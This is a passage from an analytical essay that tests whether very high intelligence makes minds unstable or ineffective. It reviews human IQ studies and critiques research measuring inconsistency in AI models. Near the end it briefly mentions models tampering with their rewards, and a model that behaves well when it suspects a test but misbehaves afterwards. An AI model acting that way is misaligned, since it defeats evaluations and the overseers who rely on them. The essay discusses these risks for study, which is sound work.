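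The definition of "pure" may explain much of this pattern. Intelligent men are less likely to develop other disorders, so those who become bipolar are more likely to count as pure cases. In the Swedish data, 26% of bipolar men in the lowest IQ group had the pure form, compared with 34% in the average group and 45% in the highest. Pure cases could therefore be more common among the most intelligent men even if intelligence did not contribute to bipolar disorder.

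In Norway, Nordmo and colleagues found a weak tendency for more intelligent men to have lower odds of bipolar disorder. Each extra step on the intelligence scale was associated with odds 0.94 times as high across all the men, and 0.92 times as high when brothers were compared. They found no clear increase in the odds among the highest scorers.

These results are easier to reconcile if something other than intelligence produced the high figure for school grades. Good grades also depend on diligence, motivation and social skills. In MacCabe and colleagues' study, top grades in childcare and in Swedish each went with roughly twice the risk of bipolar disorder, but the increase for mathematics and physics was too small to distinguish from chance. Gale and colleagues found that men with the highest scores for verbal ability had 1.34 times the average risk of pure bipolar disorder, while those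 with the highest scores for logical ability had 0.77 times the average risk, although both figures have wide margins of error. If reasoning ability raised the risk, one would expect mathematics and logic to show the strongest effect.

The early stages of the illness may also have improved some pupils' grades, since people with mild mania can have extraordinary stamina and a ready supply of words and ideas. MacCabe and colleagues tested this by excluding everyone who entered hospital soon after the exams. Excluding admissions in the first two years made little difference, but extending this to three years lowered the top pupils' risk to 1.35 times the average, with a margin of error from 0.43 to 4.28. The three-year exclusion removed nearly a third of the cases, so the result isn't conclusive either way.

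Other evidence makes it premature to dismiss a link between high IQ and bipolar disorder entirely. In a British study described in the University of Glasgow's *Scientists discover link between childhood IQ and bipolar disorder*, people who had higher IQs at age eight were more likely to report features of mania at 22 or 23, although people can report such features without having the disorder. *Impact of cognitive reserve on bipolar disorder*, a systematic review, also concludes that people who develop the disorder tend to have had high IQs beforehand.

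But even a real link would affect few people. *Somatic morbidity in bipolar disorders*, which used records of almost 8 million people, found that 0.8% had bipolar disorder. If the most intelligent people had 3.3 times that risk, about 2.6% would develop it. That rate is far too low to suggest that every superintelligence would be too unstable to be dangerous.

### Benefits that level off or reverse

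Mental health matters most for the pathology version of the argument. The version about practical ineffectiveness predicts that very intelligent people will achieve less. This threshold claim is true only if the benefit of intelligence reverses at some point. If the benefit just levels off, extra intelligence stops helping but does no harm. A plateau might still reassure someone who worries about superintelligence, because a mind on the plateau would achieve little more than a clever person does, but such a mind would not be unstable.

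Researchers often look for a reversal by fitting the curve *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², where *x* is intelligence in SDs above the average and *y* is some measure of success. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, success peaks at *x* = −*b*/(2*c*) and then declines. With *b* = 0.4 and *c* = −0.1, the peak is at 2 SD, or an IQ of 130, and many people are past it. With the same *b* and *c* = −0.02, the peak is at 10 SD, or an IQ of 250, and nobody is past it. A negative *c* is therefore evidence that very intelligent people fare worse only if the peak is low enough for some people to be past it.

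Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) made the broadest search for such a peak in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They used four studies that had followed representative groups of Americans and Britons, 48,558 people in all, with the earliest data from 1957. They tested whether a curve fitted the relationship between ability in youth and later education, work, health and social life better than a straight line. Higher ability went with better results on most measures and was practically unrelated to the others. On average, adding a curve explained only another 0.1% of the variation between people. Nearly all the curves were too slight to matter or did not reappear in another group or a later survey.

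Brown and colleagues found no sign that higher ability does harm or that it stops helping beyond some threshold. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that intelligence hardly matters above an IQ of about 120, but weaker evidence about the extremes. If IQs follow a bell curve, only about 1,100 of the 48,558 people would have had an IQ above 130, so even a sharp decline among the top few hundred might barely affect the average fit.

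Some outcomes do rise and then fall as ability increases. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, compared the test results of 5,858 Britons at age 10 with their finances in their forties. Most financial measures moved in one direction as ability rose, but people with average ability had more debt than people with either low or high ability. They suggest that people with low ability may struggle to get credit, while people with high ability may not need it. The curve has the shape that the threshold claim predicts, but the decline is in debt, so it favors the most intelligent people.

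They also cite an analysis of job performance studies, only 5% to 6% of which found a curved relationship between ability and performance. Chance alone would produce about that many if the relationship were always straight and each study used the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth compares highly able people with one another, whereas most population studies treat them as a single category. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. According to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), it has followed more than 6,000 people. Most had scored in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests at about age 12 or 13, and then accepted an invitation to a talent search. There they took the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for pupils several years older. The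 SAT was hard enough to distinguish between children who had all reached the top of the school tests.

The highest scorers in this group earned doctorates more often than lower scorers, which suggests that the benefits of intelligence don't stop somewhere in the top 1%. Medical Xpress (2007) reports that by age 33, 50% of those who had scored above 700 on the SAT had a doctorate, compared with 30% of those who had scored nearer 500 and about 1% of Americans in general.

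The participants continued to do well. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* followed two groups from the study for four decades. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents.

A separate programme at Duke University identified 259 children with estimated IQs of at least 160. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) found that by age 40, 37% of them had doctorates and 9% held patents. The share with doctorates was lower than among the top scorers in Stanley's study, but Makel and colleagues describe the two groups as equally able, so the gap probably comes from some other difference between the programmes.

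These studies include only children whom someone noticed and entered for a test, so they don't represent all very intelligent children. This makes comparisons with the general population doubtful, but matters less for comparisons between participants who all entered in the same way. In a 2015 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, a statistician who had been one of the participants pointed out that they could equally be called children with a talent for standardised tests. Many went into law and medicine, which in his view were natural choices for people who were good at taking tests but had little to do with mathematics. A doctorate is also an academic achievement, so it may reflect a person's liking for study more than their general effectiveness.

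Some abilities measured by tests may level off as intelligence rises, even if achievement does not. According to Clearer Thinking, a 2013 study by Jauk and colleagues found thresholds above which intelligence no longer predicted how well people came up with creative ideas, but no threshold for creative achievement.

### The plateau among top earners

The best-known evidence of a plateau in achievement comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the army intelligence test scores of 59,387 men with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Average scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that family resources or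 luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

The study measures how intelligent high earners are, not how much intelligent people earn, so this result does not establish the reversal that the threshold claim needs. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a group of 1,000 men might include 100 who are very intelligent. Five of these 100 have top incomes and 30 are in the next band down. Among the other 900, nine have top incomes and 36 are in the next band.

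Very intelligent men then make up 30 of the 66 men in the second band (45%), but only five of the 14 at the top (36%). Average intelligence is therefore lower at the top than in the second band, as it was in Sweden. Yet very intelligent men are five times as likely as the others to reach the top (5% compared with 1%). The Swedish result suggests that the highest salaries depend heavily on things other than intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that being more intelligent lowers a man's pay.

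The plateau is also in dispute. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* replies to Keuschnigg and colleagues with evidence that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether looking at the ability of high earners or the earnings of able people. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges that the Swedish result may not hold for women or for other countries.

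Another possible weakness is that the army scored the men only from 1 to 9. The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) notes that about 15% of them scored 8 or 9, so the scale can't distinguish a clever man from a brilliant one. This could hide some differences among the highest earners, but it probably doesn't explain the whole plateau, because the average score there was only about 7.4 and had plenty of room to rise.

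### How far up the evidence reaches

All of these findings are correlations. Poor mental health in adolescence may lower test scores, which would make low intelligence look more harmful than it is. Intelligent people also tend to have more education, more money and less stressful jobs, which could hide some direct harm from intelligence itself. When Nordmo and colleagues adjusted for education, the odds ratio for each extra step in intelligence moved from 0.84 to 0.88, so education explained part of the benefit but wasn't hiding an overall harm. They couldn't adjust for everything, however, and a machine wouldn't have the social advantages that intelligent people tend to have.

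Studies that test children may also include some "gifted" people who become fairly ordinary adults, which would hide both the benefits and the drawbacks of very high intelligence. Petrova (2026), in *Early giftedness rarely lasts into adulthood, large developmental study finds*, reports that children with very high scores at an early age seldom keep them, because ability shifts a good deal before it settles in adolescence. The army tests are more reliable in this respect because the men took them at about 18.

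The most serious limit of population studies is that their highest category is usually broad. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 3% of the men in Norway's top group would have had an IQ above 145. If those men had a 30% chance of a diagnosis, as high as the rate among the least intelligent men, and the rest of the group had a 10% chance, the rate for the whole group would rise only to about 10.7%, and the graph would look much the same. But if the 30% rate began at an IQ of 130, it would apply to more than half of the group and raise the group's rate to about 21%, which the researchers could hardly have missed.

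## Selected samples and life stories: where the troubled genius comes from

The Norwegian records and UK Biobank suggest that very intelligent people are, on the whole, at least as healthy as others. Many people still believe that genius and misery go together. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who chose to join a high-IQ society or whose troubles made them famous.

### The Mensa survey

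For *High intelligence* (2018), Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues surveyed members of American Mensa, which admits people who have scored in the top 2% on an approved intelligence test. Mensa emailed a link to the questionnaire to the about 20,000 of its 55,000 members who had agreed to help with research in general, and 3,715 completed enough of it for the analysis. Respondents reported which illnesses they had, and whether a professional had diagnosed each one or they only suspected it. The researchers had no comparison group of their own, so they compared the answers with figures from national surveys.

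| Condition | National average | Mensa, diagnosed | Mensa, diagnosed or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 9.5% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| Anxiety disorders | 10.9% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Attention deficit disorders | 4.1% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Environmental allergies | 10.6% | 33.2% | 45.9% |
| Asthma | 7.4% | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| Autoimmune disease | 8.0% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

Karpinski and colleagues explain these figures with a "hyper brain, hyper body" theory. It builds on the work of the Polish psychiatrist Kazimierz Dąbrowski, who thought gifted people react unusually strongly to their surroundings. According to the theory, intelligent people notice more, so they brood and worry more. Even a clothing label or an odd noise can hurt them, and constant small irritations keep the body under stress until the immune system malfunctions. The theory would provide a mechanism for the pathology version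 of the threshold claim, but the survey did not test it. Karpinski and colleagues included questions about stress in the questionnaire but left the answers out of their analysis.

The main weakness of the survey is that hardly anyone who qualifies for Mensa joins it. About 6 million Americans are in the top 2% for intelligence, and fewer than 1% of them are members, so a modest difference in who joins can greatly change the results. Suppose 20% of the people who qualify are distressed, for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. Of these, 10% join, perhaps because they are lonely, but only 5% of the rest do. Out of every 1,000 people who qualify, 20 distressed people and 40 others become members, so a third of the members are distressed.

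Surveys add another round of selection, because people with an illness may be more willing to answer questions about it. If 30% of the distressed members reply but only 20% of the others do, six distressed people and eight others respond, and the share in distress rises to 43%.

Selection alone could explain the Mensa figure for anxiety if people with an anxiety disorder were about twice as likely as other equally intelligent people to end up in the survey, which is easy to believe. For mood disorders, they would have to be about 3.5 times as likely. That could happen if they were almost twice as likely to join Mensa and then almost twice as likely to reply to the survey, but it is a lot to attribute to selection.

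The comparison with national figures may explain some of the rest. The national figure for depression counts people who had an episode within a year, while a Mensa member diagnosed 20 years ago might still report having the disorder. Williams and colleagues criticise the survey for selection bias. They also found more eczema among highly intelligent people in UK Biobank, but not more asthma.

The Mensa members did not seem ineffective, whatever their health. About 42% of those who reported their income had earned more than $100,000 in their best year.

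### Terman's gifted children

In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren, most with IQs above 140, for a study that followed them for the rest of their lives. His staff relied heavily on teachers to nominate bright pupils, so the sample was not representative, but it was not made up of children who had volunteered because they were unhappy. Terman found that gifted children were generally healthy, contrary to the popular belief that they were sickly and soon burned out.

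In *The Outsiders*, Towers (1987) argued that Terman had played down bad news in his own data. The essay appeared in the journal of the Prometheus Society, which is much more selective than Mensa. In the early 1950s, when Terman's subjects were about 41, they took a hard verbal test and his team rated how well adjusted they were. Men whose adjustment was rated satisfactory averaged 136 points on the test, men with some maladjustment 146, and men with serious maladjustment 153. The women's scores showed a similar but weaker pattern. Towers calculated that the share of men with some or serious maladjustment rose from 13% among the lowest scorers to 45% among the highest.

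This is harder to dismiss than the Mensa survey because it compares gifted people with one another. It also suggests that problems increase with ability at levels where the Norwegian army's test barely measured differences between men.

The figures are less dramatic than they sound. "Some maladjustment" included mild anxiety, feelings of inferiority and merely odd behaviour, and by Terman's definition it did not markedly interfere with a person's life or achievements. Fitting a bell curve to each group's scores gives nearly the same percentages as Towers found, and implies that only about 50 men were in the top band. About seven of them would have been seriously maladjusted, whereas the average rate for all the men would have given three or four.

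Towers was also alarmed that maladjustment among the women rose from 18% to 33% in 12 years. But anyone who had ever had a breakdown stayed in the serious category, even after a full recovery, so the category was bound to grow as the group aged. The test was also purely verbal, so the link may be with verbal ability rather than with intelligence in general, as with bipolar disorder in Sweden.

Terman pointed out that many of the most successful men in the group also had high scores. Towers thought this was beside the point, which it is if the question is whether intelligent people suffer more. But it matters a great deal to whether they accomplish anything.

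Regression to the mean often helps explain stories about gifted children who never fulfilled their promise. *Genius Revisited Revisited* discusses a follow-up of 210 former pupils of Hunter College Elementary School in New York, who had an average IQ of 157 when the school chose them as small children. By middle age, many were doctors, lawyers or professors, but the researchers were disappointed that none had revolutionised a field. If such early scores correlate at 0.58 with adult scores, for example, the pupils' expected average in adulthood is 100 + 0.58 × 57, or about 133. Most of them probably no longer had extraordinary intelligence to waste. Even among people with extraordinary intelligence, revolutionising a field is so rare that a group of 210 might easily include nobody who did it.

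### Too far ahead of the group

Towers turned to Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, to explain why very gifted people might be unhappy. In 1916, Hollingworth was teaching a course on children with intellectual disabilities and wanted to show her students a bright child for contrast. Two teachers nominated an eight-year-old boy, who scored an IQ of at least 187. *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (Hollingworth, 1942) describes her 23-year search for similar children, which found only 12, including the boy, in and around New York. Hundreds of the children she tested came to her because someone had already noticed their gifts. She died before she could finish the book or write the part she expected to be most interesting, an account of what the 12 did as adults.

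Their scores would be much lower on a modern test. Testers at the time divided a child's mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average 15-year-old had an IQ of about 188.

In passages that Towers quotes, Hollingworth suggested that an IQ of about 125 to 155 is best for a successful and well-rounded personality. She thought children above 170 were too clever for most people to understand and too rare to find friends like themselves. She also observed that children would rarely follow a leader whose IQ was more than about 30 points above their own.

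She describes a shortage of suitable company, not a failure of the child's mind, although her account sounds like a claim that intelligence itself becomes harmful above some threshold. She adds that the shortage eases with age, because adults can seek out like-minded people. An AI might not want company, and if it did, its makers could run more copies of it.

Two of Hollingworth's other observations are closer to the version of the argument in which high intelligence makes people ineffective. She noticed that some gifted people are good at so many things that they start too many projects and finish none, because their lives are no longer than anyone else's. That limit matters less to a system that can work on many projects in parallel. She also thought that bright pupils who never face a challenge learn to be idle. That, rather than intelligence itself, could explain why Cegłowski's roommate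 had so little ambition.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested a similar idea on adults. The study covered 379 mid-level managers, mostly in Europe, and obtained intelligence scores for 171 of them. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated each manager anonymously. The companies' personnel departments supplied the raters' names, so the managers could not pick friends to rate them. On most measures of good leadership, ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell.

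The researchers had predicted a peak from a theory that Simonton published in 1985. It assumes that leaders can win over people less intelligent than themselves, but only those within 1 SD, because people further below can't follow what the leader says. People who are more intelligent than the leader are potential critics. The leader does best where followers outnumber critics by the widest margin. If the leader is *x* SDs above the group's average, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the group below the leader, that margin is:

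[Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*x*)]

It is greatest when *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2.

| Leader's position above the group average | Can follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 0.5 SD | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 1.2 SD | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 2 SD | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 3 SD | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

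A lead of 1.2 SD is about 18 IQ points. Antonakis and colleagues estimated that the people around these managers had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted a peak at 124. The observed peak of 120 was within the margin of error. In a group with an average IQ of 130, the same theory would put the peak at 148. The theory is about the gap between a leader and a group, so it doesn't imply that a mind starts to fail at 120 or any other level.

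The study also measured how good the managers seemed to others, not what their teams achieved. Antonakis and colleagues warn that very intelligent leaders may be effective even if the people around them don't think so. They note that the brightest American presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins, yet historians rate brighter presidents' performance much more highly.

*Very intelligent people make less effective leaders* (Fradera, 2017) reports that the cleverest managers used good leadership styles less than others did, but were no more likely to use harmful ones, such as leaving their teams to fend for themselves. The decline in good styles was reportedly clear above an IQ of 128, but if the scores follow a bell curve, only about 14 of the 171 managers scored above that.

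The theory has a different implication for an AI that can adapt how it speaks. The theory assumes that intelligent leaders don't simplify their message, because some listeners would find this condescending and others would think the leader unsophisticated. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if leaders could simplify successfully, comprehension would no longer matter. The margin would then be Φ(*x*) − [1 − Φ(*x*)], which keeps rising with the leader's intelligence, though at a slowing rate.

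A manager speaking at a meeting has to choose one level for everybody, but a language model can talk to each person separately, in terms that suit them. If the gap is mainly a problem of communication, a superintelligence could probably avoid most of it.

### "The Inappropriately Excluded"

In *The Inappropriately Excluded*, Ferguson (2015) made the much stronger claim that the chance of entering and staying in an elite profession, such as medicine or academia, peaks at an IQ of about 133 and is 97% lower at 150.

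Ferguson used studies of people in elite professions, including one of 148 Cambridge University faculty members with an average IQ of 126 and an SD of 6.3. He did not follow people with IQs of 150 to see what became of them. He assumed that the scores in these professions followed a bell curve, then divided that curve by the one for the whole population. The professional curve is much narrower, so it drops faster at the top, and the ratio has to fall eventually, whatever actually happens to very intelligent people.

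The writer Gwern demonstrated the problem with two simulations in the comments under Ferguson's essay. In the first, everyone with an IQ of at least 120 enters an elite profession and nobody else does. Those who enter have an average IQ of 127 and an SD of 6.1, very close to the Cambridge figures, even though a very high IQ keeps nobody out. In the second, the chance of entering one rises from 50% at an IQ of 120 to more than 95% at 150, and the average is 128 with an SD of 6.5. So few people have an IQ of 150 that whether they succeed barely affects either figure.

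Ferguson's better argument is that nobody in the Cambridge study scored above 139. If everyone with an IQ above 120 had an equal chance of a post, about six of the 148 should have scored above 140. One possible reason is that the test had a ceiling, which Gwern mentions as a source of bias. A shortage of very high scorers can also hide a link between ability and skill, and Kell and Wai argue in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that this often happens in studies of experts.

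Other critics cited Stanley's study of mathematically precocious children. Ferguson (2015) conceded in his reply that the exclusion might be less dramatic than he had claimed. *Choosing Exclusion* (2023) adds that very bright people may not want these jobs, since other jobs pay about as well and are less stressful.

Even if Ferguson were right about the numbers, his essay would give little support to the threshold claim. He rejects the idea that very intelligent people have some compensating flaw, and blames their difficulties on schools and workplaces that don't suit them. He also cites a 1952 study of 64 eminent scientists, whose average IQ he puts at about 144 on the modern scale, as evidence that people in this range do outstanding work if they get the chance.

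Ferguson explains the exclusion by combining Hollingworth's 30-point limit with Simonton's theory. He thinks people with IQs above 150 can't lead or advise leaders, because neither followers nor leaders understand them. *Choosing Exclusion* replies that advice can pass through intermediaries. A chief executive with an IQ of 125 could hire a head of technology with an IQ of 145, who could hire staff with IQs of 165. A superintelligence could likewise use a series of less capable models to explain its plans to people.

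In the comments, Ferguson argued that some ideas are too hard to simplify. His example was the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle whose right answer seems wrong to most people. But people often act on advice they don't fully understand, as patients do when they take medicine, so an AI with a good record might not need to be understood.

### William James Sidis

Towers begins his essay with Sidis, probably the most famous example of a genius who achieved little. Sidis entered Harvard at 11, lectured to its mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies in his first year, and graduated at 16. He soon gave up an academic career. He drifted from one menial job to another and collected streetcar transfers before dying at 46.

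Towers also credits Sidis with more than 40 languages and an IQ of 250 to 300. That IQ is not a meaningful measurement, because 250 is 10 SD above the mean on the modern scale, and a bell curve predicts that nobody in history would have reached it. Towers blames Sidis's retreat from mathematics on a painful childhood as a public prodigy, not on his intelligence.

In a comment on Ferguson's essay, a former president of the Prometheus Society who knew Towers said that members used to debate whether such failures were really common, or whether they remembered them more because it upset them more when a brilliant person's life went wrong. The commenter had since written a partial rebuttal of the Sidis story, and doubted that there was good evidence that lives get worse above an IQ of 140.

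Even if the whole legend were true, it would prove only that brilliance and failure can coexist. That is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees success, but we still wouldn't know how often brilliance and failure occur together, because few people write essays about prodigies who went on to lead ordinary, contented lives.

Hollingworth's cases are better in this respect because she set out to describe every child she found above a fixed score, but there were only 12. If 10% of all such children failed as adults, a group of 12 would include no failures about 28% of the time and three or more about 11% of the time, so even a complete record of their adult lives would have left the true rate very uncertain.

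We can't tell from Sidis's life why he failed, either. To blame his intelligence, we would need to know how a less intelligent boy would have coped with the same parents and publicity. Norbert Wiener, another prodigy, had an unhappy childhood with a domineering father, but he went on to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The argument that a superintelligence would be harmless because minds fail above some level of intelligence requires nearly all minds above that level to fail. Wiener's success is therefore stronger evidence against the argument than Sidis's failure is for it.

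## Experiments on whether more capable AI models are less consistent

Studies of people can't show how the same mind would behave if it were more intelligent. Experiments on AI models come closer, because developers often release one design in several sizes. Researchers can also measure how consistent each model is by asking it the same question dozens of times, with no memory of its earlier answers.

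These experiments mainly test the version of the threshold claim in which an agent becomes ineffective in practice, still acting but achieving little. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave the name "hot mess theory" to the idea that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the usual assumption behind fears about superintelligence, that a very intelligent machine would also pursue its goals very consistently. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, he argued, yet they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. He also observed that when language models did something unexpected, they hardly ever seemed to be pursuing a different goal, and that a slight change in the wording of the prompt often changed what they did.

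### A survey about crows, companies and chatbots

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the idea with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Four people listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different raters ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

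Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that one group of raters thought more intelligent were, on average, the ones that the other group thought less coherent. The raters agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence often differed widely, which suggests that they understood the question differently. They were also few, and all were scientists who knew Sohl-Dickstein, who described the survey as a pilot.

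One objection is that simple behaviour merely looks coherent. The raters had to consider how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing a single fixed goal, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and whether it was self-undermining. A thermostat does very well on the first criterion because it does only one thing, while Google does badly because it does many things, even though they need not conflict. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a similar worry that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of a crow's actions. Only self-undermining behaviour is close to what the threshold claim predicts, and the survey can't separate it from complexity.

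The raters also thought AI models were much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that natural selection preserves extra intelligence only in animals that put it to good use. This fits the sceptics' point that animal studies may understate the risk of breakdown in minds that did not evolve. But the ratings were impressions of models from early 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

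### Two kinds of error

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. Variance is the inconsistent part, like that of a scale whose reading changes every time you step on it. The two add up as follows:

error = bias² + variance

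Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

The researchers add up the variance on all the questions in a set and divide the sum by the total error. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, as it would if it were competently pursuing the wrong goal. A score of 1 means that all of its error comes from inconsistency.

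Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes less erratic. The first two rows of this table compare two hypothetical models:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Larger model, averaging six attempts | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% |

Error-incoherence is 25% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one, because bias has fallen faster than variance. But the larger model's variance is 0.06 instead of 0.10, so its answers vary less from one attempt to the next, and its total error is only a quarter as large. Someone who saw only the rise in error-incoherence might wrongly conclude that the larger model was less consistent.

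### What the experiments found

The experiments used models current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also fixed real software bugs in SWE-bench and answered questions about their attitudes to topics such as being switched off. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

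The most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on software tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

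Deliberately allowing a model more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with more room to reason are better at detecting and correcting their mistakes.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on every group of MMLU questions. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell with size. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

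To study this in a simpler setting, the researchers trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to imitate a program that moves in small downhill steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Each model learned to predict the program's next step. They then let the models take 2,048 steps on their own from thousands of starting points and recorded where they finished. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

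In this neat demonstration, each model always took the same path from the same starting point. The variance therefore measures how widely the finishing points were scattered when the starting points differed, not whether a model would act differently on a second attempt.

Finally, the researchers tested the effect of averaging several attempts. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *n* attempts divided the variance by about *n* and left the bias unchanged. The last row of the table above applies this to the larger hypothetical model. With six attempts, its variance falls from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 60% to 20%. Inconsistency is therefore fairly easy to reduce when a task is easy to repeat, but much harder when an action can't be undone. For example, an agent can't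 send six versions of an email and then average them.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves through an enormous space of possible states as it writes, and hardly any of the systems that could do this would reliably pursue a fixed goal. One critic replied that hardly any would write grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. A researcher on the project accepted the comparison and said it illustrated the point that developers have to work hard for every useful property, including reliable pursuit of a goal. That is true, but developers are already working hard on reliability because customers want agents that can finish long tasks.

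### Whether the measure captures incoherence

The paper drew heavy criticism online when it appeared in early 2026, much of it about the word "incoherence". A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything gets a perfect score for consistency. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so the measure would count some of that skill as variance. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, even if it almost never failed.

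The researchers accepted part of this. One of them agreed that the word had caused confusion and that the paper measured only whether a model's errors were consistent from one attempt to the next. They now use the narrower term "error-incoherence". But they maintained that the kind of error matters even when errors are rare, because a very capable model whose remaining failures are inconsistent is less likely to work steadily towards a goal that nobody gave it.

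Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the paper's data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a deeper problem. On multiple-choice questions, the measure counts error as variance whenever a model's most common answer is the right one. Two models that answer a question correctly 60% and 99% of the time can therefore both have an error-incoherence of nearly 100%. When Graham and colleagues applied conventional measures of consistency to the same data, most showed the opposite trend, with larger models more consistent.

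The software tasks have a similar problem, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a model passes a certain test with probability *p*, and each failure counts as an error of 1. Its average error is 1 − *p*. The consistent part is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is:

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises from 20% to 90% if a model improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 90% of the time. Over many tests the relationship is looser, because a model that always passes the easy tests and always fails the hard ones has an error-incoherence of zero. Still, some of the rise on hard questions may have occurred only because larger models had begun to get them right.

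This flaw is less damaging to the result about longer reasoning. Error-incoherence rose on the questions that took longer, even though models were less accurate on them, which by itself would tend to lower it.

That result has a different weakness, since the difficulty of the question may explain it. Comparing attempts at the same question was meant to rule this out, but one critic pointed out that it doesn't quite do so. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make almost any of them seem plausible. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering it. An attempt may also run long because the model is already confused. To find out whether long reasoning causes inconsistency, researchers have to control the length themselves, and here the evidence conflicts. Larger reasoning budgets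 slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models, but in an experiment that Hägele and colleagues cite, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) made models overthink by inserting extra text and found that their answers varied more.

### Whether the conclusions follow

Critics also thought the paper presented its findings selectively. Its summary says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but in most of the experiments on language models, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as the models grew. One researcher replied that two of the three settings, the survey and the synthetic task, showed a clear rise. Those two settings are the weakest for this purpose, because the survey records opinions and the synthetic task uses models about a thousandth the size of a small chatbot. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the paper, which now fairly describes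 an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

They also conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Critics objected to drawing such conclusions about superintelligence from models like these. A researcher replied that trends in small models have often predicted the behaviour of much larger ones, and that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments. This defence is weakened because the trend with size is unclear.

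The conclusion also leaves out two important kinds of failure. The first, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, comes from rewarding a model for the wrong thing. Their tasks carried little risk of this because they had well-defined right answers. Where developers do reward the wrong thing, which is how models learn to tamper with their rewards, Hägele and colleagues expect consistent error to become dominant as models grow more capable. The second is deception. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would produce no errors to analyse, however consistently it misbehaved afterwards.

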